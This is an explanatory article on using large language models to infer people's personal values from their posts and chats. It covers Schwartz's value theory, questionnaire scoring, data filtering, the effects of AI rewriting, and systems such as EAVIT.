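# Inferring a person's values from everyday text with large language models

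## Personal values, questionnaires and the proposal to read text instead

Personal values are the broad goals that people hold important across situations, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Psychologists normally measure them with questionnaires. A smaller line of research tries to infer them from text people have already written for their own purposes, such as blogs, social-media posts and chat histories, and recent work uses a large language model (LLM) to read that text. An LLM is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, so a researcher can give it the definition of a value and ask whether a post expresses it.

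Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the case for this most directly in *EAVIT*, which presents their system for labelling the values in a piece of text. In a case study, they suggest running such a system over "passively collected text data" to measure a person's values without asking them any questions. They expect the data to cost little and the results to have "high credibility". They also credit the method with "strong non-falsifiability", meaning that people would find it hard to fake. In their example, a selfish person will probably not answer no to "Do you care about others?" on a questionnaire, but may well show selfishness in what they leave on social networks. The experiment behind the suggestion used an LLM to play the survey respondents, so it included no real person's posts.

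### Values, attitudes, preferences and traits

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the theory of values that most of this research uses. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. An attitude is narrower because it concerns a particular action, object or situation, such as a tax or a politician. People also rank their values by importance, and this ranking is what characterises a person. Most people think well of both honesty and success, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

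Preferences and beliefs also differ from values. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a preference as what someone selects over something else and a belief as what someone views as true. A commuter who prefers the train to the car may care about the environment, or may just like to read on the way. Personality traits are harder to distinguish from values because the same word often names both. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of kindness, which as a trait is a tendency to behave kindly and as a value is the goal of being kind, which motivates the person who holds it. The two often go together, but a short-tempered man can value kindness highly and still be unkind every day.

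These distinctions matter for text because much of what people post is opinion about particular things. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer someone's value priorities from specific opinions, since several values may lie behind any one of them. A person who names freedom of speech as the most important goal for society is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but might also belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Opinions also depend on circumstances, and posts respond to the news at least as much as survey answers do. Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a well-known four-question scale, the number of respondents who counted as materialists changed substantially, depending on whether people were worried about inflation or unemployment at the time.

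Schwartz allows that a researcher could get around the problem by asking many opinion questions across many areas of life and looking for underlying consistencies, though there may not be any. No general survey has room for that many questions. Several years of someone's posts might supply the material at almost no expense, provided they cover many areas of life. This is arguably a better argument for the proposal than the one about faking.

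### The circle of values

Schwartz derives the values from three things every human group has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of the group. The original theory has ten values, and a refined version divides the same range of values into nineteen. The table follows the definitions in Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*.

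| Higher-order group | Value | Goal | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of actions likely to upset others or break social norms | Rules, interpersonal |
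| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal, societal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
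| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

The refined theory adds two values that sit on borders. Face (keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation) is between power and security, and humility is between conservation and self-transcendence.

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row is a neighbour of the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives the example of achievement. It is compatible with power, because personal success tends to raise a person's standing over others, but it conflicts with benevolence, because pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping people who need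 it. Similarly, seeking novelty undermines keeping old customs.

The circle of values predicts that if an attitude is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who prioritised conformity and tradition tended to disagree, and people who prioritised universalism and hedonism tended to agree. Values inferred from text should fit the same circle. If a method found that the people who scored highest on tradition also scored highest on stimulation, an error in the method would be a more likely explanation than an error in the theory.

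The lines between neighbouring values are drawn for convenience, like the lines between colours in a spectrum. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, tested the nineteen-value version on 6,059 people in ten countries and found that respondents did distinguish the narrower values. The finer division can matter because the ten-value version combines concern for the security of society and concern for personal safety into a single score. In a study they cite from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted a negative view of immigration, while concern for personal safety did not predict it.

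### How the questionnaires ask

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) grew out of an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose respondents ranked single words such as "freedom". The SVS has 57 items, each an abstract term, such as "equality", with a short gloss. Respondents first pick their most and least important values from the list as anchors, then rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The method assumes that people have put their values into words for themselves and can report them, and respondents with little schooling find the survey difficult.

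The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) asks about values indirectly. It describes people, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait, for conformity, is of a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. The researcher infers the respondent's values from these ratings, so the PVQ also relies on inference, but everyone responds to the same portraits. Versions with 21 and 40 items measure the ten values, and the revised PVQ-RR has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen. Schwartz reports that nine in ten respondents finish the PVQ-RR in four to eight minutes, so using text instead would save little time in a study of two hundred volunteers. It would save far more in a study of a million people, and it could include people who wrote twenty years ago and can no longer be reached.

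Questionnaires also have trouble with context. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews that tested a new 20-item scale, which the European Social Survey has used since its 2025–26 round. Several Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as the person they were before the war or the person they had become. The survey team added the word "now" to the instructions.

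Raw ratings need one correction before anyone can read them as priorities. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's scores. This is centring. Take two invented respondents and, to keep the sums short, four values on a scale from 1 to 6:

| | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Average |
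|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ana, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ben, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Ana seems to care more about everything on the raw scores, but after centring the two have identical priorities. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, give the usual reason for centring, which is that values guide behaviour through their importance relative to one another. They also note that a plain average over all items gives more weight to values with more items, so for one of their scales they averaged within each value first and then across values.

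Centred scores always add up to zero, so they cannot distinguish someone who cares intensely about many things from someone who cares mildly about the same things in the same order. Because some researchers object to centring, *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* reports tests on both centred and raw scores.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together across people, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise and fall in perfect step). Lake and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which the importance people placed on tradition correlated with their traditional behaviour a year later at 0.63 among those who valued tradition highly, but at only 0.22 among those who cared little for it. If writing works like other behaviour, a person's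 posts should give better evidence about their most important values than about their less important ones.

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is with itself. Researchers can check it by repeating the measurement after some weeks, comparing two halves of it, or testing whether the items for one value draw similar answers. A statistic called alpha measures the last of these, and higher is better, up to 1. In Schwartz's comparison of his own instruments, the average alpha for the ten values is 0.57 with the 21-item PVQ and 0.77 with the PVQ-RR. The low figures are partly deliberate, because Schwartz chose varied items to cover each broad value fully, and answers to varied items agree less. But they also mean that the questionnaire scores are somewhat imprecise, so no inference from text can be expected to match them perfectly.

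Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a program that labelled every post about family as benevolence would give perfectly consistent results but would often be wrong. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, use several standard forms of validity. For construct validity, they ask whether scores behave as the theory requires, for example by forming the circle. Concurrent validity is how well scores agree with another measure of the same thing, and predictive validity is how well they forecast behaviour or outcomes.

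### Held values and expressed values

A questionnaire is active measurement. The researcher chooses the questions and asks every respondent about every value, and respondents know that someone is studying their answers. Passive measurement uses text that people have already written. This avoids the artificial situation, but the writer has chosen the topics, and someone who posts only about football may never give any evidence about tradition or universalism. Some studies fall in between. Yun and colleagues had 20 participants text a chatbot for a month, then used an LLM to infer their values from the conversations. The LLM worked from conversations rather than questionnaire answers, but the conversations took place because of the research.

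The values a text expresses can differ from the values its writer holds more generally. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, give the example of a woman who argues for her own judgment with a colleague but defers to her mother on the same question. A PVQ would produce one profile for her, while her two chat histories would produce two, and Koo and colleagues regard neither as more authentic. They call the values each chat shows her "demonstrated values", because they think different relationships bring out different values. This is compatible with Schwartz's theory, which accepts that people's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones. Schwartz also notes that researchers can reword his questionnaires to ask only about work or family. A year of office messages may be good evidence of how someone weighs values at work but poor evidence of their general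 profile.

A passage can also mention a value to reject it. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) instructs annotators to label "I never went to church" as an expression of tradition, although it contradicts that value, and to judge the writer's stance separately. Any profile drawn from text also depends on how the reader, whether a person or a model, interprets that text. For *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people labelled the values in 5,211 social-media posts, and they often disagreed about which values a post expressed.

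### From word counts to language models

The early tools, typical of the 2010s, relied on word counts. Researchers drew up a dictionary of words for each value and counted how often a writer used them. Counting takes few resources and anyone can check it, but it ignores context. Ye and colleagues give the example of a blog post whose writer is delighted by a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. Both suggest achievement, but word counting misses them because the post contains none of the dictionary's achievement words. It counts "friendly" and "goal", although they describe the pupil at the next desk, and it counts "money" as a sign of power, although the word refers to money that someone picked up.

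Trained classifiers came next. These are earlier, smaller language models, such as BERT, that learn to assign labels from hand-labelled examples. Much of the training material consisted of arguments, each giving a position on a public question and a reason for it. A 2022 collection held about 5,000 arguments, and its successor, used in a public competition in 2023, held about 9,000. The classifiers handled context far better than a dictionary can. But their makers judged them on whether they labelled texts correctly, and Ye and colleagues point out that nobody had validated them as measures of individual people's values.

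With LLMs, researchers could define the values in the prompt instead of assembling a large set of labelled texts. Ye and colleagues had one model break blog posts into short statements of the writer's outlook, had a second model judge which values each statement supported or opposed, and averaged the results for each writer. They compared these averages with scores from a values dictionary across 791 blogs. For the four higher-order groups of values, the two methods correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. Ye and colleagues treat this as support for their method because the correlations have the expected sign. But correlations this close to zero mean that a writer's score from one method barely predicts their score from the other. At least one of the methods must be measuring something other than the writer's values, and comparing their results on the same text cannot show which. Researchers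 need evidence from outside the text, which they usually get by asking the writers themselves.

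## Choosing the text and the people

Researchers can check a profile against a person's own answers only if that person wrote the text the profile is based on. Much of the text in a social-media account is not the owner's own writing. The account may include reposts, advertisements, song lyrics and, in recent years, paragraphs by a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to decide which text counts as evidence, and about whom, before giving any of it to a model.

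### From public posts to interviews

Sources of text differ in how much a researcher or a system prompts the writer. The table lists them from least to most prompted, though the order in the middle is debatable.

| Source | What prompts the writer | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Events, friends and the platform | Large archives that can go back many years | People write for an audience, and many post little |
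| Private messages | The other person in the conversation | Everyday decisions and disagreements, with less public display | Each conversation shows the writer in one relationship |
| Chats with an AI | The user's own task, then the AI's replies | Some people describe choices they are still weighing | Many messages are plain requests for help, and the replies may influence the user |
| Essays on request | A researcher's question | Everyone covers the same subject, which makes people comparable | Writers know that someone will study the text, and may have an AI write it |
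| Interviews | A researcher's questions and follow-ups | The interviewer can raise subjects the person never would | Interviews are slow and expensive, and people may try to please the interviewer |

Texts within a category also differ. For example, logs of someone's ordinary use of an assistant exist whether or not anyone studies them, but Yun and colleagues arranged the chatbot conversations they studied.

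Even a public comment is partly prompted, because the thread supplies the subject. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) asked 234 people from India and the United States to comment on one of two randomly assigned Reddit threads. On a thread about same-sex marriage, tradition made up 22.7% of the value expressions in the Indian comments and 9.1% in the American ones. On a thread about Islam, the two countries did not differ significantly. Shahid and colleagues attribute the difference to people's stances, since far more of the Indian participants opposed same-sex marriage. Someone who had collected only the thread about Islam would have missed this difference. Schwartz sees the same hazard in specific opinions, and the remedy in both cases is to use text on many subjects.

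Private messages are hard to interpret on their own. "Do whatever you like" may be generous or furious, depending on what came before. Koo and colleagues therefore gave their model the whole conversation, including the other person's messages, but told it to judge only one of the two writers.

### Separating a person's own words from everything else

*Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) gives the most detailed account of cleaning a large collection. Milkova and Rudnev generated one million random user IDs for VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and between August 2022 and January 2025 downloaded every public text post they could find under those IDs. The oldest posts date from 2007.

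| Stage | Posts remaining | Users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Public text posts | 7,498,657 | 155,629 |
| Posts with Cyrillic text and at least two words | 5,561,547 | 122,668 |
| After removal of spam and non-personal content | 3,583,536 | 103,242 |
| Posts that express a value or concern politics | 1,105,085 | 53,606 |

To filter out spam, Milkova and Rudnev first wrote rules to catch its typical phrases and duplicated fragments, then used the posts they had caught to train a classifier that could find more. This removed advertisements, automatic messages from apps and posts on behalf of organisations, which made up more than a third of the posts that had reached this stage.

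A second classifier screened for posts that express any value. The team had developed it in an earlier study, *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media* (Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya, 2023), which counted a post as expressing a value if it reflected the importance of some idea, phenomenon or quality. "Have a good weekend" should not count, because people say it out of habit, even though it sounds benevolent. A third classifier selected political posts, because experts who reviewed the results thought these were also likely to express values. It added about 65,000 posts that the second classifier had not selected.

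Relying on an LLM to ignore irrelevant text is risky. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) failed to recognise 75% of the spam that experts had identified. Current models would probably do better, but the difficulty is partly due to the text itself. Advertisements for business courses contain a lot of language about success and self-improvement, so a model checking for achievement will detect it. Quotations cause similar trouble. ChatGPT labelled an aphorism attributed to Voltaire, about everything in the world being a trial, a punishment or a reward, as expressing values, but the experts did not.

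The crowd-workers in the same study made the opposite mistake, often seeing no values in posts about politics, travel, enjoying life or pride in one's children. A filter trained only on their labels would discard much of the evidence about people who live for pleasure, so those people's profiles would show too little hedonism.

The pipeline has two gaps for anyone who wants to profile individuals. Milkova and Rudnev collected reposts and link titles along with original posts, and they describe no step specifically for removing reposts, although their discussion of limitations refers to "original posts". They also say that they did not explicitly exclude bots. Neither gap matters much for their own purpose, which was to study the values that circulate on the network rather than the values of its users. The 2023 paper suggests that detecting users' values from posts "might be a futile quest".

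A profile of one person needs a stricter rule about reposts. Sharing someone else's prayer or political slogan is probably some evidence of a person's values, but people also share things to amuse a friend or mock the author. A researcher could score reposts separately from the person's own writing, then check whether adding them brings the profile closer to the person's questionnaire answers.

### Who and what is missing

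Only 15.6% of the million user numbers led to a public profile with text on it. The rest belonged to private, deleted or inaccessible accounts, or to people who had posted no text. About a third of the users with public text had at least one post that passed all the filters. Half of these users had three such posts or fewer, but the average was 20.6 because a few users wrote a great deal. A random sample of posts therefore represents people very poorly. Milkova and colleagues warn that profiles built from posts would describe "a small and atypical group". When they assembled their training data, they added one random post from each of 997 users so that the most prolific would not dominate.

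People also do not write about everything that matters to them. In the VKontakte posts, self-direction and benevolence were among the most common values and power and conformity among the least common, which matches recent surveys of Russians. But stimulation ranked near the top in the posts and security near the bottom, while the surveys show the reverse. Milkova and Rudnev suggest that how often people express a value does not always match how important it is to them. Part of the gap may be labelling error, since their model tends to label posts as openness to change when experts label them differently. Still, people plausibly post more about exciting events, such as holidays, than about keeping safe.

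The audience people expect affects what they write about and how they word it. Many of the benevolent posts on VKontakte are public declarations of love to children, parents and friends. A man who would do anything for his family but finds such declarations embarrassing leaves no evidence of this kind. The 2023 paper argues that posting follows rituals and protects a person's image more than it expresses values directly. This is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, but it does apply to posts about birthdays and public holidays.

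Some text is removed before researchers see it. *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (2020) used the Facebook archives of student volunteers, who had to remove sensitive posts before sharing the archives. This protected the students, but the removed posts may well have included those about religion, politics and family quarrels, where values conflict most openly.

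Censorship removes text on a larger scale. Milkova and Rudnev collected their data after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while the state was prosecuting people for social-media posts, and they think it plausible that some users made their accounts private or left the network. Someone who never mentions the war may support it, may not care or may be afraid, and we cannot tell which from the posts. Censorship may also change which values appear together. In Schwartz's circle, universalism is some distance from security and tradition, but in the VKontakte posts it tended to appear with both, often in patriotic appeals to defend the country and bring peace. Milkova and Rudnev attribute this to weak civic institutions. Another possible explanation is that people who would have expressed universalism by opposing the war could not safely do so.

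When an archive goes back years, researchers also have to decide which period to describe. The 2020 Facebook study justifies using old posts by arguing that values are fairly stable, which is reasonable for most people over a few years. But the Ukrainian refugees who asked whether to answer a survey as their pre-war selves would have faced the same question about their timelines. Using only the last year or two of text would avoid this problem but leave less to work with.

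### How much text is enough

Most of the evidence on how much text is needed comes from research on personality traits. *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (2021) compared three tools on texts of 100, 600, 1,200 and 3,000 words. Estimates from fewer than 100 words were unreliable, most scores settled between 600 and 1,200 words, and the researchers expected no improvement beyond 3,000. They checked whether the scores stopped changing, which tests reliability but not validity.

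*25 Tweets to Know You* (2017) instead tested accuracy by comparing predictions with people's measured traits. Its new method did as well with 25 tweets as the best earlier method with 200, so the amount needed depends heavily on the method. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also sets its minimum at 25 posts per person. It cites earlier work in which trait estimates varied much less as the sample grew from about 20 tweets to 100, then steadied more gradually at around 200. It treats 200 tweets as roughly equal to 5,000 words, which makes 25 tweets about 625 words, close to the lower end of the range in the GitHub study.

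Values probably need more text than traits do. The personality tools draw on a person's whole way of writing, including small words that appear in every sentence, but a method that looks for value expressions can only use the posts that contain them. The VKontakte figures give a rough idea of the difference. About 31% of the posts left after spam removal expressed a value or concerned politics, and the model found conformity in 8.9% of those. For a typical user, this means:

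| Personal posts | Posts that express a value or concern politics | Posts that express self-direction | Posts that express conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 31 | 13 | 3 |
| 200 | 62 | 26 | 5 |

Finding ten posts about conformity would take about 365 personal posts. The rates will differ between people and platforms, but the imbalance between values is likely to remain. It would be better to set a minimum for each value than a single one for the whole profile, since 100 posts may be plenty for self-direction but far too few for conformity. A value's score should be left blank when a person's posts don't meet its minimum.

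Studies of values vary widely in how much text they have per person. In the Facebook study, the least active student had 12 posts and the most active 20,971, with an average of 3,067. *Whose Values?* describes an earlier project that built profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, about 600 each. Setting a high minimum number of posts gives steadier scores but excludes more of the people who post little. *Digital Twins* chose a minimum of 25 posts partly to avoid losing too many users. Any study that sets a minimum should report how many people it excluded and how they differed from those who stayed.

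### Text written with AI, or after talking to one

AI can affect the evidence by influencing the writer or by writing part of the text. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested the first possibility in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers record in advance) with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit. One concerned a better-paid job in another city, away from where the person's partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a different third of the PVQ-RR.

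The conditions differed only at the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any value.

Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person put personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) above social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the people who only read the summary, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values:

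| Chatbot | Shift on the questionnaire's 1–6 scale | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size d is the shift divided by the standard deviation of people's starting scores, so the shift was between a third and a half of the typical spread between people. Most of the shift came from higher self-enhancement. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were close to zero.

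The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time to think may explain some of the shift. A shift that fades by the next task should hardly affect a profile based on years of posts. It matters more for chat logs, because the user writes nearly all of the text during such a conversation. It also matters for any test that compares a profile with a questionnaire, since people may give unusual answers straight after a chat. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or after a delay.

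The experiment did not infer values from the advice people wrote, so it is unknown whether a text-based profile would also have changed. But the advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its vocabulary with the participant's own chat than with another participant's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. Deleting the AI's messages from a log therefore does not remove all of the AI's language from it.

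When the AI rewrites the text, the effect is much larger. Shahid and colleagues collected 336 comments on same-sex marriage and Islam and had GPT-4 rewrite each one to be more constructive. GPT-4 also labelled the values in both versions, and two of the researchers reviewed and corrected its labels.

| Value | Share of value expressions in the original comments | Share after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
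| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% |

Writers whose views differed from GPT-4's lost the most in the rewriting. Among opponents of same-sex marriage, tradition fell from 29.9% to 9.4%. When the rewriting changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, it moved the stance towards neutrality or support in 91% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage would affect the country's heritage and culture, and GPT-4 changed this to say that it would not necessarily affect them. A profile based on the rewritten comment would attribute the other side's values to the writer.

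Asking for a comment to be made respectful and balanced encourages changes of this kind, and correcting spelling would presumably do far less harm. But the instructions were not entirely artificial, because for 102 of the comments, participants chose their own and could ask for new versions until they were satisfied.

A fixed correction for AI text would be hard to devise, because the distortion depends on the task and the model. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and LLMs for the moral of a story. The LLMs' answers expressed security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power and hedonism less often. Benevolence rose in both studies, but security rose in one and fell in the other. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, compared six LLMs with 100 American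 crowd-workers on 30 everyday tasks. The models often disagreed with the people and with one another about which values to favour.

Heavy use of AI would also make people look more alike. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by LLMs in 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the main arguments in the human essays were unique, against 3.4% in the LLM essays, and the LLMs took strong positions less often. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that LLMs' value profiles are close together, at the edge of the human range. If many people let a chatbot write their posts, their profiles would probably move towards that edge, and the differences the researcher wants to measure would shrink.

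Text that someone writes with an AI can still be useful for inferring their values. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote scenarios about science funding and satellite cybersecurity while an AI suggested passages. They accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions. The AI mostly supplied structure and physical detail, while the people supplied the emotions and the inner point of view, which seem more likely to reflect their values. The researchers could tell who had contributed what because they had a record of every suggestion, which a finished post on a social network doesn't include.

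Text written on request may also be AI-generated. Wu and Piper told their participants not to use AI, then discarded about 12% of the answers because they closely resembled AI-generated ones. Participants may have written some of those answers themselves, since many people will draw the same short lesson from the same story. Rahman and colleagues took a simpler precaution and disabled pasting in the text box. Researchers using existing archives can keep only text written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the profile will then describe people as they were at least four years ago.

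## Detecting values in a single post

Once the text is down to a person's own words, someone has to decide which values each post expresses. Take this invented post:

> Mum keeps warning me that the mountain road is dangerous and that I'd be safe if I stayed at my uncle's firm. Handed in my notice anyway. Leaving Monday, no idea where I'll sleep on Tuesday.

Most readers would probably say that the writer values adventure (stimulation) and making their own decisions (self-direction). The post also mentions security, but the mother values it and the writer rejects it. Ignoring her advice is arguably evidence that the writer doesn't value conformity either.

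### One post, three methods

The table shows what each of the three main methods would probably make of this post, given how it works.

| | Stimulation | Self-direction | Security | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's own position | For | For | Against | Against |
| Word list | Missed | Missed | Found, and counted as important | Missed |
| Trained classifier | Perhaps found | Perhaps found | Found, without a direction | Probably missed |
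| LLM with definitions | Found | Found | Found, with a direction only if asked | Perhaps found |

The word list is the Personal Values Dictionary, which contains 1,068 words. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues describe how they built it in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. At least two experts assigned each candidate word to a single value, and the team then kept the words that tended to appear together in real texts. A program counts the words for each value and subtracts the writer's overall rate of value words, which is similar to centring questionnaire scores.

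In the invented post, "warning", "dangerous" and "safe" all count towards security because Ponizovskiy and colleagues assume that people who care about security talk more about both danger and safety. That may hold over a year of posts, but it gives the wrong answer for this one. The phrases that suggest adventure, such as "leaving Monday" and "no idea", are too ordinary for a list of value words.

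The same word can also express different values in different contexts. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues ran the dictionary on American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, the Republican ones contained more openness words than the Democratic ones, although Republican supporters tend to value openness less. They suggest that a party can use "freedom" and "liberty" to defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership, and that this use is closer to conservation.

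A trained classifier can recognise phrases that no list would include. It gives each value a probability and assigns the label if the probability passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Values that are rare in the training examples seldom pass it. For instance, a classifier might give stimulation, the invented post's main value, a probability of 0.3 and so omit it, but a threshold of 0.2 would include it. Yeste and Rosso (2026) found in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* that adjusting the threshold improved their classifier far more than any of the extra information they gave it, such as neighbouring sentences or the topic.

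An LLM works from definitions of the values. In the definitions that Zhu and colleagues use, stimulation includes being daring, and one form of conformity includes following one's parents. An LLM can connect a post to both values even if it contains neither phrase. But these definitions come from a collection of arguments on public questions, and nearly every line begins with "arguments towards". Someone announcing that they quit their job isn't arguing for anything, so a researcher studying posts should rewrite the definitions to also cover decisions, complaints and plans.

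### How EAVIT works

EAVIT combines a small trained model with an LLM. Zhu and colleagues designed it to solve two problems they found when they asked GPT models directly for the values in a text. The value definitions take up about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model given the whole list tended to choose values near its beginning and end. When they asked about one value at a time instead, the models answered yes more than 60% of the time. Having the models reason before answering reduced this to 40% but used more tokens.

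EAVIT shortens the list before the large model sees it:

1. Zhu and colleagues train a small model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on hand-labelled arguments. GPT-4o-mini adds a short explanation to each label and writes about 8,000 more examples, many of them for rare values.
2. The small model labels the new text five times. Its answers vary, so the share of runs that find a value is a rough measure of how certain it is.
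3. EAVIT accepts a value if the share is above 0.8 and drops it if the share is below 0.2. With five runs, this means accepting the values found every time and dropping those never found.
4. The values in between go to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, together with their definitions and no others. The larger model judges each one relevant or irrelevant.

The benchmark uses twenty values, the nineteen of the refined theory plus objectivity, and on average only 3.3 of them reach the last step. For the invented post, the five runs might come out like this:

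| Value | Runs that find it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 5 | EAVIT accepts it |
| Self-direction: action | 4 | The larger LLM decides |
| Security: personal | 3 | The larger LLM decides |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1 | The larger LLM decides |
| The other sixteen | 0 | EAVIT drops them |

The larger LLM can correct the small model only where the small model is inconsistent. If the small model makes the same mistake five times, the mistake remains in the result.

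Researchers usually score labels with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose that 10 posts in 100 express conformity, and a model gives the label to 8 posts, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.67. Accuracy is misleading for rare values. A model that never gave the label would be correct on 90 of the 100 posts, but its F1 would be zero.

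On Touché23-ValueEval, the arguments from the 2023 competition, EAVIT reached an F1 of 0.69 with GPT-4o as the larger model. The best result from prompting GPT-4o alone was 0.58, and the small model alone scored 0.57. Much of the gain seems to come from the shorter list of values. When Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the values that the small model had never found, F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.59.

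EAVIT sent about 450 tokens per text to the larger model, while the best GPT-4o prompting method used 3,600. With GPT-4o-mini, EAVIT labelled about 3,400 arguments for $0.27. Asking the same model to reason about each value separately before answering cost $1.90. At those rates, labelling 3,000 posts from each of 200 people would cost about $50 with EAVIT and about $335 with separate questions. Neither sum is likely to decide whether a study goes ahead, so the gain in accuracy matters more.

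EAVIT was trained and tested on arguments, so its score of 0.69 doesn't show how well it would do on posts such as captioned holiday photos or complaints about the neighbours.

### Results from 2026

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so EAVIT's results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer studies report very different scores, mostly because they use different tasks.

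Yeste and Rosso used about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, roughly half of which express no value. Their classifier detected fairly well whether a sentence expressed any value, with an F1 of 0.73. Identifying the specific value was much harder. F1 averaged over the nineteen values, with rare values counting as much as common ones, was 0.28 with the usual threshold, 0.315 with an adjusted threshold and 0.33 when the predictions of several classifiers were combined by voting.

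A later paper, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), compared trained classifiers with LLMs that were given only the definitions. The best classifier scored 0.31 and the best LLM 0.24, although the LLM was several hundred times larger. However, the classifiers had been trained on about 45,000 labelled sentences of the same kind as those in the test, and the LLMs were open models from 2024 and 2025. Someone labelling private messages has no such training set, so the classifiers might well do no better than the LLMs there.

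Yeste and Rosso also found that giving the models the whole article helped the classifiers but made the LLMs slightly worse. The LLMs did better when the prompt included two short notes on values that were relevant to the sentence, such as one on how caring for one's group differs from concern for everyone. Two random notes helped little or not at all. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that LLMs do better with a few relevant definitions than with all of them.

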